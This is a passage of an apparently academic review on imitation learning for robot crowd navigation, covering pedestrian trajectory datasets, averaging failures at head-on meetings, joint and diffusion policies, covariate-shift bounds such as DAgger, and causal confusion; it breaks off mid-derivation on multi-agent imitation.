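In dense crowds, distance can govern how people arrange themselves, rather than time to collision. Cordes and colleagues describe a crowd with an Intrusion number, which measures how far people are inside one another's personal space, and an Avoidance number, which measures how imminent their collisions are. They find that time to collision best describes the arrangement when intrusion is low, and distance best describes it when few collisions are imminent. People shuffling forward in a queue, for example, are very close together but hardly about to collide. A policy that learned to respond to approaching people on an open campus has learned little about how close to stand.

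This doesn't necessarily conflict with the bottleneck result, because people who are close together can still be walking into one another's paths. But it does mean density alone is a poor guide to which rule applies.

Doorways cause trouble because a difference of a few centimetres can change the right action from walking to stopping. When two people reach a door at almost the same time, the one slightly ahead should go through and the other should wait. A network that blends nearby examples may do something in between, such as edging into the doorway at half speed.

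TrajNet++ excludes many of these encounters by design. It uses real recordings in which walls and other surroundings had little influence on where people went. For its simulated scenes, it uses ORCA to send four to six people across a circle, all towards the middle. Each simulation was repeated many times with everyone's position shifted slightly, and the scene was discarded if the paths changed substantially in any repeat. Discarding these scenes is reasonable for a prediction test, since no predictor could be expected to get them right, but it removes the encounters in which generalising smoothly from similar examples is most likely to fail.

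Groups violate the assumption that neighbours' effects are additive. Two strangers 1.5 metres apart may leave a gap that others can walk through, while two friends talking at the same distance do not. The two pairs can have identical positions and velocities, so a policy given only those inputs has to treat them alike.

The same goes for people who do not yield. For the first few steps, a man about to step aside and a man reading his phone may look the same in the data. If nearly everyone in the recordings steps aside, the policy will predict that both men will, and Yao and colleagues' results show how serious the consequences can be.

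### Do newer, denser recordings fill the gap?

Some scenes that studies call dense are not very crowded. *HiCrowd* (2026) takes its dense episodes from parts of ETH and UCY with at least five people present. That minimum is a third of the average that Finet and colleagues report. To test more crowded conditions, the study adds two simulated streams of people walking in opposite directions. Each simulated person keeps a constant velocity of about 0.9 metres per second, so the streams add no examples of people avoiding anyone.

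The number of people in view is also an unreliable measure of crowding. GigaTraj, a 2024 dataset, averages 313 people per frame, about 20 times as many as ETH and UCY, but its cameras cover very large areas, so those people may be well spread out.

*Dense Crowd Dynamics and Pedestrian Trajectories* adds recordings from Lyon's Festival of Lights, with about 7,000 paths and densities of up to 4 people per square metre, eight times the highest in ETH and UCY. For about 30 seconds, the researchers tracked by hand everyone they could see in an area near a fountain where opposing flows met.

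The Lyon team also tried to record physical contact. They asked 24 students to walk through the crowd and press a stopwatch whenever they bumped into someone, not counting light brushes of clothing. Sixteen returned usable lists, and the researchers could match eight of those to satellite positions, which were accurate to about 10 metres. These eight records show when and roughly where people collided but not how the people around them were moving, so a policy cannot learn from them how to avoid a bump or recover from one.

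For *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024) recorded a busy campus intersection to test a method for inferring several people's rewards at once. They report a path entropy of 1.061 bits for the resulting dataset, Speedway, compared with 0.336 for Waymo's dataset and 0.475 for INTERACTION. But those two are driving datasets, and road traffic ought to be more orderly than a campus crossing.

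Speedway also draws its 500 examples from only 20 pedestrian paths, five in each of four directions. Chandra and colleagues kept these after removing people who stood still or appeared at the edge of the sensor's view, then combined the paths in threes to make four sets of 125. Unless all 20 people were there at the same time, many of the combinations put together people who never met, so their paths contain no response to one another.

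ACME has much wider coverage. Marpally and colleagues sought out blind corners, intersections and narrow corridors. The average distance between the two closest people in each frame was larger than in all but one of the datasets they compared, so by that measure ACME is sparser than most. But the distance varied more than in any of the others, with a standard deviation of 4.76 metres, so the dataset includes both crowded and nearly empty scenes. At the busier sites in Japan and Singapore, more of the close encounters were with someone directly in front or behind, as people followed one another in lanes.

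They also ran a standard route planner on the scenes the robots had driven through, giving it a goal 5 metres ahead every second. They adapted this test from Raj and colleagues, who had found that ordinary planners matched the SCAND drivers in up to 80% of scenarios. On ACME the planner failed twice as often per minute as on SCAND, and four times as often per 5 metres travelled. It usually failed because a person was standing on the goal. When the planner found a route, its route differed from the human driver's by about as much as in the older datasets. These results are good evidence that ACME is more crowded, but weaker evidence that its drivers faced more difficult encounters.

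ACME does include some people who failed to make way. In Singapore and Spain, the operators had the robot say "Excuse Me" or "Please Give Way" when people blocked its path, and "Attention! Robot Here" at blind corners or to people looking at their phones. These recordings are valuable because most datasets lack such encounters. However, a policy that outputs only velocities cannot copy the announcements, and if its observations leave out the speech, it may learn that blocked paths clear by themselves.

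The newer datasets therefore reduce the shortage of dense scenes and awkward layouts much more than the shortage of near-collisions. Dense data may also not be enough unless training changes too. Korbmacher and colleagues used laboratory recordings from Jülich of two streams of people walking towards each other along a corridor, at average densities of up to 3 people per square metre. The learned predictors had lower displacement errors than the hand-written rules at every density but predicted many more collisions, especially in the densest scenes. A lack of dense examples cannot explain these collisions, because the networks had trained on such scenes. Their training penalised only distance from the recorded path.

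## What can a recorded path not tell about a person's decision?

Penalising a policy for its distance from the recorded path treats that path as the only right answer. In the example from the first section, a woman drifted left as a man walked towards her. The recording shows her step and what followed, but not whether she could just as easily have stepped right, or what the man would have done if she had. It also doesn't show whether she had a reason that the camera missed, such as a friend on her left or a train to catch, or whether part of her movement was chance, so that she could have moved differently in exactly the same circumstances.

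| What is unknown | More recordings | Richer sensors | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths the person might equally have taken | Show what other people did in similar situations | Add little | Can put a person in nearly the same situation again |
| Hidden causes (goal, haste, gaze, companions, attention) | Add little unless someone measures the causes | Can capture gaze, posture and companions | Can assign a goal or a deadline |
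| How others would have responded | Show responses only to the actions people chose | Add little | Can have one participant act as instructed |
| Randomness | Mix it up with the hidden causes | Reduce what looks random | Can set an upper limit on it by repetition |

### Causes outside the data

Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Ratatouille*, cloned a policy from 11 hours of driving a robot around a busy campus in Toronto. They note that the driver could guess people's intentions from subtle body cues, while the robot's inputs contained only positions. If the driver slows down because someone's shoulders have started to turn, the training data include the slowdown but not the reason for it. They suggest giving the driver virtual-reality goggles that show only what the robot observes. That would remove the mismatch, but the driver would have less information and might drive worse.

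The other solution is to give the robot more information. Finet and colleagues list a few datasets that include gaze or head orientation. One of them, THÖR, is an hour of laboratory recording with about four people in view at a time, too few to make a crowd. No sensor can directly detect that someone is late or wants to reach the far exit.

An experimenter can set the conditions of a decision instead of measuring them. *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024) placed participants at a crosswalk in virtual reality, varied how an automated vehicle braked and how the virtual pedestrians nearby behaved, and shuffled the order of the trials. If people cross more often under one kind of braking than another, a hidden difference between the situations is unlikely to be the reason, because the researchers built both. But the virtual pedestrians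 followed a script, and crossing a road differs from weaving through a crowd.

Personal style is another hidden cause of a person's decisions. Karnan and colleagues' network could usually tell two SCAND drivers apart, but its inputs included the path the driver took next, which shows driving style directly. They add that many of the ten-second stretches contained no social interaction that could distinguish the drivers. The result is reasonable evidence that the drivers had different habits, but weaker evidence that they would have handled the same encounter differently, because they never faced the same one.

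### Several continuations of one situation

In *The Garden of Forking Paths*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2019) tried to collect paths that people could have taken but did not. They rebuilt seven filmed scenes in a 3D simulator, chose 127 pedestrians, and marked about three plausible destinations for each, such as a parked car or the entrance to a building. Annotators watched the first five seconds of a scene, then steered the pedestrian to a given destination without bumping into anyone. This produced 750 paths, an average of 5.9 per pedestrian.

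The dataset shows that the same past path can lead to several sensible future paths, and it lets researchers score a predictor against more than one of them. But the researchers chose the destinations, which leaves only about two paths for each pedestrian and destination. The annotators steered a figure on a screen, so they faced no physical risk. The other pedestrians were replayed from recordings, so the dataset doesn't show how they would have responded to each alternative path. Liang and colleagues also left out the crowded UCY campus scene because they could not rebuild it in the simulator.

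Repeated crossings in a laboratory or a marked-out square avoid some of these problems. In *Go left or right?* (2019), Xiao, Gao and colleagues spaced people evenly around a circle in Beijing and asked them all to walk to the opposite point at the same time, as fast as possible. The shortest routes all met in the middle, so everyone had to choose a side. They ran each combination of two circle sizes and groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 four times. The 64 participants made 960 crossings and went round on the right in 68.75% of them.

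People seem to have personal leanings towards one side that they don't always follow. The 69% figure alone can't show this, because it would be the same if 69% of people always went right and the rest always went left, or if everyone had a 69% chance of going right each time. Only six of the 64 participants chose the same side in every run, which rules out the first explanation. Five of those six always went right, whereas the second explanation predicts about 0.2 such participants, given about 15 runs each. Handedness, sex and height did not explain the leanings, although only three participants were left-handed.

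Randomness explains at most the remaining variation within each person, and probably less. The starting positions were symmetrical, but the other walkers could choose differently in each run, and participants may have remembered how the last run went. In the smaller circle, fewer people went right as the crowd grew, which suggests that some changed sides when their way was blocked.

The split between left and right also depends on the setting. In *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019), more people turned left than right to get round an obstacle in a corridor. The study suggests that they were more used to walking on the left.

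### What least squares does with two good options

Behaviour cloning usually minimises squared error, as Xu and Karamouzas do for their cloned policy. Imagine a head-on meeting in which some recorded walkers sidestep to the right at 0.5 metres per second and the others to the left at the same speed. Movement to the right counts as positive, and p is the share of walkers who go right. If the inputs do not reveal which side a walker will choose, the policy has to output a single sideways velocity a for all of them, with an expected squared error of

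L(a) = p(0.5 − a)² + (1 − p)(−0.5 − a)²

The error is smallest when a is the average of the recorded velocities, which is p − 0.5. When the walkers split evenly between the two sides, this average is zero, so the policy walks straight ahead, which none of them did. Walking straight has an expected error of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a full sidestep to either side.

With a 70/30 split, the policy drifts right at 0.2 metres per second. In the previous section, the woman and the man were just under a second from touching. If he keeps straight on and she sidesteps at 0.5 metres per second, she clears him by about 7 centimetres. At 0.2 metres per second, she would have moved only about 23 centimetres sideways by the time they drew level, so they collide.

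Finet and colleagues warn that predictors with a single output can fail catastrophically in this way. The same arithmetic explains the half-speed compromise at the doorway. Better inputs reduce the problem. If head orientation identified a group of walkers of whom 95% were about to go right, their average would be 0.45 metres per second, nearly a full sidestep.

In a closed loop, the error can also correct itself. Once a policy has drifted slightly to the right, it is in the same position as people who had already chosen the right, and their average movement is a proper sidestep. Most recorded instants probably come after the choice. In the Beijing experiments, the side that people favoured within their first metre matched their final side in more than 70% of crossings, and the match reached 90% about a third of the way across. This may partly explain why a single-valued continuous policy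 in Han and colleagues' study still reached 93.5% success. With an even split between left and right, however, only noise pushes the policy to one side, and the other person may be too close by the time it does.

### When each agent picks its own side

The obvious fix is to choose one of the recorded options at random, in the recorded proportions. This works for walking round a pillar, because only the walker has to choose a side.

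When two people meet head-on, they pass each other if both go to their own right or both to their own left, and block each other otherwise. If each goes right with probability p, independently of the other, the chance of a conflict is 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when p is 0.5 and 42% when p is 0.7. At the proportions Xiao and colleagues found, it is 43%. Checking either agent alone would not reveal the problem, because each goes right exactly as often as people do.

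Real people rarely block each other this often, because their choices are linked. The table compares two agents that sample independently with hypothetical recordings in which every pair passed smoothly. In both rows, each individual goes right 70% of the time.

| | Both go right | Both go left | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pairs | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Independent sampling | 49% | 9% | 42% |

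If people independently go right 70% of the time, a robot that always goes right would conflict with them in 30% of meetings, compared with 42% for a robot that samples from the same 70/30 split. Two robots that always go right would never conflict with each other. So a robot has little need to reproduce human variety in its own actions, though it does need to expect it from people. But where 70% of people go left, always going right would cause a conflict in 70% of meetings.

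### What a joint model adds

A joint model gives probabilities to combinations of paths, such as "both go right", instead of to each person's path separately. It can therefore learn the top row of the table, which two separate models cannot represent if the choices are still open when both predictions are made. Kretzschmar and colleagues had built a joint mixture model by 2016.

The usual scores do not show this advantage. Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Joint Metrics Matter* that scoring each person separately misses predictions in which people walk through each other or friends drift apart. When they added a joint score to the training of an existing predictor, its joint errors on the ETH and UCY datasets were 7% lower than the previous best.

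Samavi, Lem and colleagues (2025), in *SICNav-Diffusion*, tested whether joint prediction also helps a robot. They altered a predictor that handled one person at a time so that it predicted everyone together. On ETH and UCY, the average best-of-20 error per person barely changed, from 0.29 metres to 0.28. That score can combine one person's path from the third guess with a neighbour's from the twelfth. When all the paths had to come from the same guess, the error fell from 0.41 metres to 0.35.

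They then gave each predictor to the same planner, which steered a robot past three simulated people in a corridor 1.75 metres wide. Across 500 runs, the robot with joint predictions came to a complete stop 0.20 times per second, compared with 0.38 for the robot with individual predictions. Their success rates were 100% and 98%, and their collision rates were almost the same. In 240 laboratory runs with a real robot and up to three people, divided among four predictors, the joint version gave the quickest and most direct journeys when two or three people were present. Its predictions for individual people were not consistently more accurate in those runs, which fits the idea that the benefit comes from correctly predicting how people's movements combine.

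However, the planner also used ORCA, a hand-written rule, to adjust each predicted path so that nobody collided with anyone else or with the robot's own plan. Its predictions of how people would respond to the robot therefore came from this rule rather than from the recordings. The simulated people also followed ORCA, with settings hidden from the robot, so in simulation these predictions were nearly correct by design. The laboratory runs are better evidence that the predictions were good enough for real people.

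A robot that uses a joint model still has to watch how the person opposite starts to move and be ready to change sides, because the model alone does not coordinate them. If the robot samples "both go left" from the model and steps left, the other person doesn't know what it sampled and may step to their right, into the robot's path.

### Mixture and diffusion policies

Many newer policies can represent several options. A mixture policy, for example, outputs a few candidate velocities, each with a probability and a spread. In the head-on meeting, it could assign a 70% probability to sidestepping right and 30% to sidestepping left, with almost no probability on the velocities in between.

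A diffusion policy produces an action by removing noise. Training adds random noise to the recorded actions, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy action and the observation. To act, the policy starts with a random velocity and removes the estimated noise in several steps, until the result resembles a recorded action. A starting velocity well to the right becomes a sidestep to the right, and another becomes a sidestep to the left. The policy therefore avoids the useless average of the two, even though its training still minimises a squared error.

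*Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (Li and Garcke, 2026) compares choosing one velocity at a time with planning several ahead. The tests took place in a simulated square 12 metres across with 20 people, none of whom reacted to the robot. Li and Garcke trained a diffusion policy to imitate about 3,000 demonstration runs, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The version that chose one velocity at a time succeeded in 86.2% of runs, no better than the 87.0% reported for CrowdNav++, an earlier reinforcement learning policy without diffusion. The version that planned five velocities, carried out the first and then planned again succeeded in 90.6%.

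The robots sometimes succeeded by leaving the square and going round the crowd, which the learned policies did in 16% to 20% of their successful runs. After retraining with walls around the square, the five-step policy succeeded in 84.7% of runs, the one-step diffusion policy in 73.7% and CrowdNav++ in 74.5%.

So being able to represent several options made no clear difference by itself. The gain came from planning several steps ahead, perhaps because a plan to pass on one side keeps the robot from switching between sides. However, the experiment was not a fair test of learning from human variety, because the demonstrations came from ORCA, which calculates a single velocity for each situation and so offered little variety to learn. A comparison using demonstrations from people might favour the diffusion policy more.

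A policy that offers several options may be more useful when a robot keeps learning after deployment. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) keeps a diffusion policy fixed and uses reinforcement learning only to choose the policy's starting noise. The robot can then try different manoeuvres without losing its original competence. The starting policy, which combined diffusion policies from several training runs, learned better than a combination of policies that each spread their actions around a single value.

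These methods get only one outcome from each recorded moment. A network can learn that the woman could have gone right only from other people who did so in similar positions. Those people may have had different reasons, and the policy will treat the effects of any reason missing from its inputs as random. Suppose 90% of recorded walkers sidestep to the right at 0.5 metres per second, while the other 10% carry straight on because they are looking at their phones. A diffusion policy that learned these proportions perfectly would make the robot walk straight at people in one encounter in ten. The averaging policy is safer here because it sidesteps at 0.45 metres per second every time, which in the earlier example still clears the man by about a centimetre.

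### Responses that nobody recorded

The responses of other people are harder to recover than the alternative paths, because pooling recordings of similar situations can give the wrong answer. The recordings might show that whenever the woman goes left, the man goes left too, but she may go left only after noticing that he has begun to lean that way. A robot that steps left expecting him to follow has mistaken the cause of her choice for its effect, and he may already be leaning to his right. A joint model trained on those recordings would make the same mistake unless its inputs included the lean.

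*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) examines what a car's camera would have recorded if the car had braked or accelerated instead. Researchers can check the answers in a world where the other road users follow predetermined behaviour, by rerunning the same scene with the new action. This check isn't possible on a real pavement, where the other people would have reacted.

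Researchers can control one of the participants. *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (2016) reports 243 trials in which a person's path crossed a robot's. In 174 of them, the person was on course to pass first when the interaction began, but in 70 of those (40%), the person gave way. Nobody who was on course to pass second went first. A policy could learn from such trials how people respond to that robot moving in that way, but it would need more trials to learn how they respond to a robot that slows down or swerves.

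A robot can also collect this evidence while it navigates. In *TRACER* (Hu, Liwang and colleagues, 2026), a system for teams of robots considers several plans and predicts how each nearby person would respond to each one. The robots carry out the first part of one plan, and the system then updates its estimate of what kind of responder each person is. It uses only people's observed responses for this update, because its predicted responses to the rejected plans are guesses and would only reinforce its existing estimates.

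These missing responses may not matter much, because a robot that can avoid people who never yield does not need to know how they would yield. Wang and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning among replayed pedestrians, and it succeeded in 91.4% of test runs. They concluded that training did not require an explicit model of how pedestrians react. Yao and colleagues' results, described in the first section, support this. But a robot that does not know how people yield may wait a long time in a packed corridor, where a gap often opens only after someone starts to move into it.

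## Why do a cloned policy's small errors grow among other agents?

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on situations that resulted from people's own actions. Once the policy controls an agent, its actions determine what it observes next, and those observations may be unlike anything in the recordings. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift.

The training score does not measure the mismatch. Given N recorded pairs of an observation oᵢ and an action aᵢ, cloning looks for the policy π with the lowest value of

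L(π) = (1/N) Σ ‖π(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Every observation oᵢ comes from a person's walk, so the loss L estimates how well the policy would do if a person had chosen all its earlier steps. A low L doesn't guarantee that the policy will do well in a situation that only the policy would reach, such as standing 20 centimetres from a wall and facing it.

### How one error can cost a whole run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a run lasts T steps and the damage at each step is scored from 0 to 1, for example 1 whenever the agent is stuck or touching someone. The agent chooses from a short list of actions (left, right, straight on, stop), so its choice either matches the demonstrator's or doesn't. Let e be the share of situations the demonstrator encounters in which their choices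 differ. The result then follows from a four-part argument.

1. Start the policy and the demonstrator in the same situation and expose them to the same random events. As long as their actions match, they meet the same situations.
2. Let eₜ be the policy's error rate at step t of the demonstrator's runs. The chance that the two part for the first time at step t is at most eₜ, because until then the policy has met only the demonstrator's situations.
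3. After they part, the training score puts no limit on how badly the policy does. It can lose 1 on every remaining step, or at most T in total.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T times the sum of all the eₜ. Since their average is e, they add up to Te, and the bound is T × Te = T²e.

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 lost steps, which is every step in the run. It therefore guarantees nothing, even though the policy matches the demonstrator 99% of the time. At one step every 0.4 seconds, the run is only 40 seconds of walking. The error rate would have to fall to 1 in 10,000 to bring the bound down to one lost step.

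Actual losses depend on how far the surroundings allow the policy to recover from errors. If errors occur independently and each one ruins the rest of the run, the policy loses about 37 of the 100 steps on average. If it recovers immediately from every error, it loses an average of one step. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an intermediate case from earlier work on predicting sequences, in which a predictor learned to produce each item from the correct previous item but had to rely on its own previous answer in the test. For the same error rate and number of steps, the paper's formula for this case gives about 29 mistakes.

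### Labelling the policy's own situations

Ross and Bagnell's solution was to let the learner influence which situations the demonstrator labels. The best-known version is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in the second paper. Santana calls DAgger the interactive extension of behaviour cloning.

DAgger starts with an ordinary cloned policy and lets it act. The demonstrator then labels each situation the policy reached with the action they would have taken there. The algorithm adds these pairs to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats the process. If one policy drifts to within 20 centimetres of a wall, the next round's data include that situation, labelled with a turn away from the wall. In the early rounds the demonstrator can also take control part of the time, so that fewer labels are wasted on situations that later policies will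 never reach.

The guarantee depends on u, the most steps that can be lost through one wrong action if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. A run in which the policy acts for ten steps before handing over differs by a single action from one in which it acts for eleven, so the expected difference in lost steps is at most u times the chance that this action is wrong. Adding up these differences over the whole run gives a bound of uTe, where e is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. With u = 1, e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is one lost step. But u can be as large as T, and then the bound is no better than before.

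In a crowd, u depends on where the mistake happens. On an open plaza, a competent walker can recover from a bad step within seconds. A robot that has edged into a doorway against a stream of people may be stuck there for a while, whoever takes over. If a collision ends the run, a single wrong action can cut off nearly all of it.

Getting the labels is a bigger obstacle. Nobody can ask a pedestrian in an old recording what she would have done in the policy's place. A supervisor could watch the robot and supply labels, but the policy would then imitate the supervisor's judgement of how to steer a robot. In a simulator, a rule such as ORCA can label any situation instantly, but the policy would learn to copy ORCA instead of people. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, with a human labelling one and a planning program the other. It outperformed earlier methods, but both games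 had a source of new labels available at any time, and trajectory datasets have none.

### When longer runs do no extra harm

The T² in the first bound comes from keeping e fixed while the runs get longer. But longer recordings also contain more examples, which should reduce e. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes work from 2024 showing that, with a suitable training loss, a longer task need not make cloning worse.

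A simplified calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the demonstrator follows one of a million possible rules, and the learner picks any rule that matches every action in 1,000 recorded runs. A rule that departs from the demonstrator's at some point in 1.7% of runs has a chance of 0.983¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28 million, of matching all 1,000. Even if nearly all of the million rules were at least that bad, the chance that any of them matched all 1,000 runs would be below 4%. We can therefore be about 96% confident that the learner's rule will match the demonstrator's throughout more than 98% of runs. The result is the same whether runs last 100 steps or 1,000.

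A run that goes wrong can still lose all its steps, so with T = 100 the expected loss is at most 1.7 steps. If we count only whether a run ends in a collision, the collision rate rises by at most 1.7 percentage points, however long the run is.

The calculation assumes that the demonstrator's rule is among the million. This assumption usually fails in crowds, because the policy's inputs leave out cues that people respond to, such as gaze. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that cannot fully match the demonstrator. These learners practise in situations they reach themselves, and recorded data is used to widen the range of situations they start from. The calculation also treats the 1,000 runs as independent, but fifteen people filmed in the same square share many encounters.

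### When no velocity is exactly right

The remaining assumption is that the learner can match an action exactly. This is reasonable when the choices are left, right, straight on and stop, but a velocity can take infinitely many values. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can approximate a smooth function ever more closely from noiseless examples and still have no chance of getting a new value exactly right. Under the first bound, any mismatch counts as an error, so a policy that outputs velocities errs at its first step and e is 1. Rounding velocities to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors can also grow.

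How far the policy drifts then depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. Suppose a policy adds a centimetre of new error at every step. If each step also removes 5% of the existing deviation, the total never exceeds 20 centimetres. If each step instead enlarges the existing deviation by 5%, the first centimetre alone grows to 1.3 metres after 100 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that such growth can happen even in very stable tasks, not just in unstable ones such as balancing a broomstick on a hand. They constructed tasks in which any disturbance dies away quickly, both when the agent does nothing and when the demonstrator is in control. A learner can reach a low error in the demonstrator's situations, but when it acts, its error is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times that figure, up to a ceiling. At T = 100, the multiplier is about 131.

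The proof uses two possible worlds, each with a demonstrator whose corrections work there but would destabilise the other world. The recordings are too few to show which world they came from. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would not imitate either demonstrator, so any smooth policy that imitates well enough will make deviations grow in at least one world. The result covers every method that learns only from the recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice.

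This proves that such tasks exist, but it doesn't prove that walking is one of them. Someone who steps 10 centimetres to the left on an empty pavement stays 10 centimetres to the left until they correct it, so the deviation neither shrinks nor grows by itself. Encounters with other people can be less stable. Small deviations grew in the circle crossings excluded from TrajNet++, and they can also grow at a doorway. Where the surroundings are unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no method that learns from recordings alone can rule out exponential growth.

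Two exceptions to the result for stable tasks are common in robotics. The first is a diffusion policy, whose randomness can vary with the situation. The second is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions and carries them all out before taking a new observation. In a simulation of one of the hard tasks, ordinary cloning with squared error drifted furthest, a diffusion policy drifted less, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. Taking no action eventually worked better than every learned policy, because the system settled by itself.

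Chunking is less attractive in a crowd. At one action every 0.4 seconds, a chunk of eight actions lasts 3.2 seconds, but the man and woman in the earlier example are less than a second from touching. At ten actions a second, the chunk lasts 0.8 seconds, which still leaves almost no time to react. Li and Garcke's five-step crowd policy replanned after every action, so chunking does not explain why it beat the one-step version.

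Cloning also avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator's corrections keep the system stable. Competent walkers correct deviations early, so recordings of them contain little of this spread. *ELLIPSE* (Dong, Chung and colleagues, 2026) adds it artificially for a stair-climbing robot. The method computes what the robot's laser scanner would have detected from slightly displaced positions and pairs those views with waypoints leading back to the demonstrated path. This works for stairs because they do not move, but pedestrians react to one another. If a researcher shifts a recorded pedestrian 30 centimetres to the left, an oncoming man in the recording still reacts to her original position.

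Dong and colleagues also found that their predictor was overconfident on new data. The regions it predicted for the next waypoint contained the true waypoint about as often as they should in training, but too rarely in testing. A robot therefore can't rely on the policy's own uncertainty estimates to decide when to stop.

The table compares the main assumptions of these results with the conditions in a crowd.

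| Result | Main assumptions | Conditions in a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning loses at most T²e | Limited cost per step; exact matches are possible | The cost can be limited, but exact matches require rounded velocities |
| DAgger loses at most uTe | A demonstrator labels the policy's own situations; exact matches are possible | Recorded pedestrians cannot supply labels; recovery is cheap in the open and can be costly at a doorway |
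| Long runs do no extra harm | The learner can represent the demonstrator's rule; exact matches are possible | Missing cues usually rule out the first, and velocities the second |
| Errors can grow exponentially even in stable tasks | Smooth policy without memory; unknown dynamics; narrow data | Many cloned policies fit the description, nobody knows exactly how neighbours will respond, and recoveries are rare |

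Crowds therefore tend not to satisfy the assumptions behind the reassuring results, and they come closer to satisfying those behind the discouraging one. But people are neither smooth nor deterministic demonstrators, so none of these theorems can be used to predict how often a cloned robot will collide.

### Learning from the wrong cue

Errors can also begin in familiar situations if the policy has learned to rely on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of what causes it. This is called causal confusion. For example, a man at a pedestrian crossing starts walking when the signal turns green, and everyone around him starts too. A policy that observes both the signal and the neighbours can predict his start from either one, and using the signal does not give a lower loss than using the neighbours.

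A policy that decides when to cross from the neighbours' movement would score about as well on further recordings from the same crossing as one that uses the signal. On the street, the policy that relies on neighbours would follow the first person who crossed on red. If every agent in a simulation ran this policy, each would wait for the others to start and nobody would cross.

Adding inputs can make causal confusion worse because each new input may provide another shortcut, yet policies need extra inputs to capture hidden causes such as gaze. More hours of recordings at the same crossing wouldn't help if the signal and the neighbours' behaviour still changed together. Recordings of people crossing alone, or waiting while others jaywalk, would separate their effects.

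A cloned policy is especially likely to learn to copy its own previous action, because people mostly keep walking at the velocity they already have. In the first section's example, copying would miss the woman's sidestep completely, with a squared error of 0.065. But if 19 out of 20 recorded instants show steady walking, a policy that never avoids anyone can still have an average squared error of only about 0.003, equivalent to a typical error of about 6 centimetres per second.

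In a recording, a person's last velocity also reflects what they had already noticed. If the woman has begun to drift left, she has probably seen the man, so a policy that copies her drift appears to be avoiding him. When the policy is in control, its last velocity reflects only its own earlier output. A robot that copies its last action stays at rest if it starts at rest, and keeps walking towards someone if it is already doing so.

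Schöller and colleagues' predictors, described in the second section, relied heavily on the latest step. This was sensible for predicting mostly steady paths, so it doesn't prove that the predictors learned a harmful shortcut, but it shows how strongly the data favour continuing as before. Removing past velocity from a policy's inputs prevents the simplest copying, although a network can reconstruct velocity from two past positions, and the robot may need to know its speed to brake in time. DAgger is more effective against this shortcut because a demonstrator would tell a stationary robot to go, and the policy can't produce that action by copying its past velocity.

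### When the neighbours are copies too

In a simulated crowd, every agent may run the same cloned policy. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested cloned policies this way in *Scenario Generalization of Data-driven Imitation Models in Crowd Simulation*. In such a crowd, one agent's error changes what its neighbours observe next.

Suppose each agent makes an error with probability 0.001 per step, independently of the others. One agent gets through 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time. The chance that 20 agents all do so is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. The T²e bound also becomes less informative with more agents. For one agent, it is 10 lost steps out of 100. For the group, the chance that someone makes an error at a given step can approach 0.02, which raises the bound to about 200 lost steps, twice the maximum possible.

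Errors by copies of one policy are unlikely to be independent, because all the copies have the same weaknesses. A difficult doorway may produce several errors at once, and a quiet stretch none. More than 14% of runs would then be error-free, but the errors that did occur would cluster when the other agents are least able to compensate. For example, two copies that meet head-on in mirror-image positions may make the same mistake at the same moment.

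One agent's error can also cause covariate shift for the agents around it. Suppose that people in the recordings stay at least a metre behind the person in front, but one copy of the policy brakes late and ends up half a metre behind another. The copy in front now has a neighbour closer behind it than in any of its training examples. If it swerves, it may enter the path of a third agent that has made no mistake.

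Whether such a disturbance dies out depends on r, the average number of new errors each error causes. If r is 0.5, one original error leads to an average of two errors in total, counting itself. If r is 0.9, it leads to ten. If r is above 1, the number of errors keeps growing until the crowd jams or thins out. This too is an illustration, and r would vary from moment to moment. It is probably larger in dense crowds, where each agent's movement affects more neighbours and leaves them less room to recover.

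Neighbours can also keep r low. If a single cloned robot drifts towards an attentive person, that person will usually step aside, and the robot may return to a familiar situation without having corrected its own error. The same policy could therefore do well when it controls one robot among people and badly when it controls twenty simulated pedestrians.

### What recordings of coordination leave out

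Recordings of people who coordinate well do not show how they would respond if somebody stopped cooperating. Suppose everyone in a corridor keeps right. If a man came down the wrong side, the people he met would stop and let him correct his course. Nobody walks on the wrong side in the recordings, so a cloned policy can match them perfectly without having learned to stop.

In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) turn this into a theorem about games played over many steps. In their set-up, a learner imitates an expert coordinator that recommends an action to each agent, as a navigation app does for drivers. They compare two measures. The value gap is how much worse off an agent can be under the learner than under the expert if everyone follows the recommendations. Regret is the most that any agent could gain by deviating while the others comply, and the regret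 gap is the learner's regret minus the expert's.

If J(L) is an agent's total reward under the learner, J(E) its reward under the expert, and J(L, d) and J(E, d) its rewards when it deviates in some way d, then its gain from deviating splits into three parts:

J(L, d) − J(L) = [J(L, d) − J(E, d)] + [J(E, d) − J(E)] + [J(E) − J(L)]

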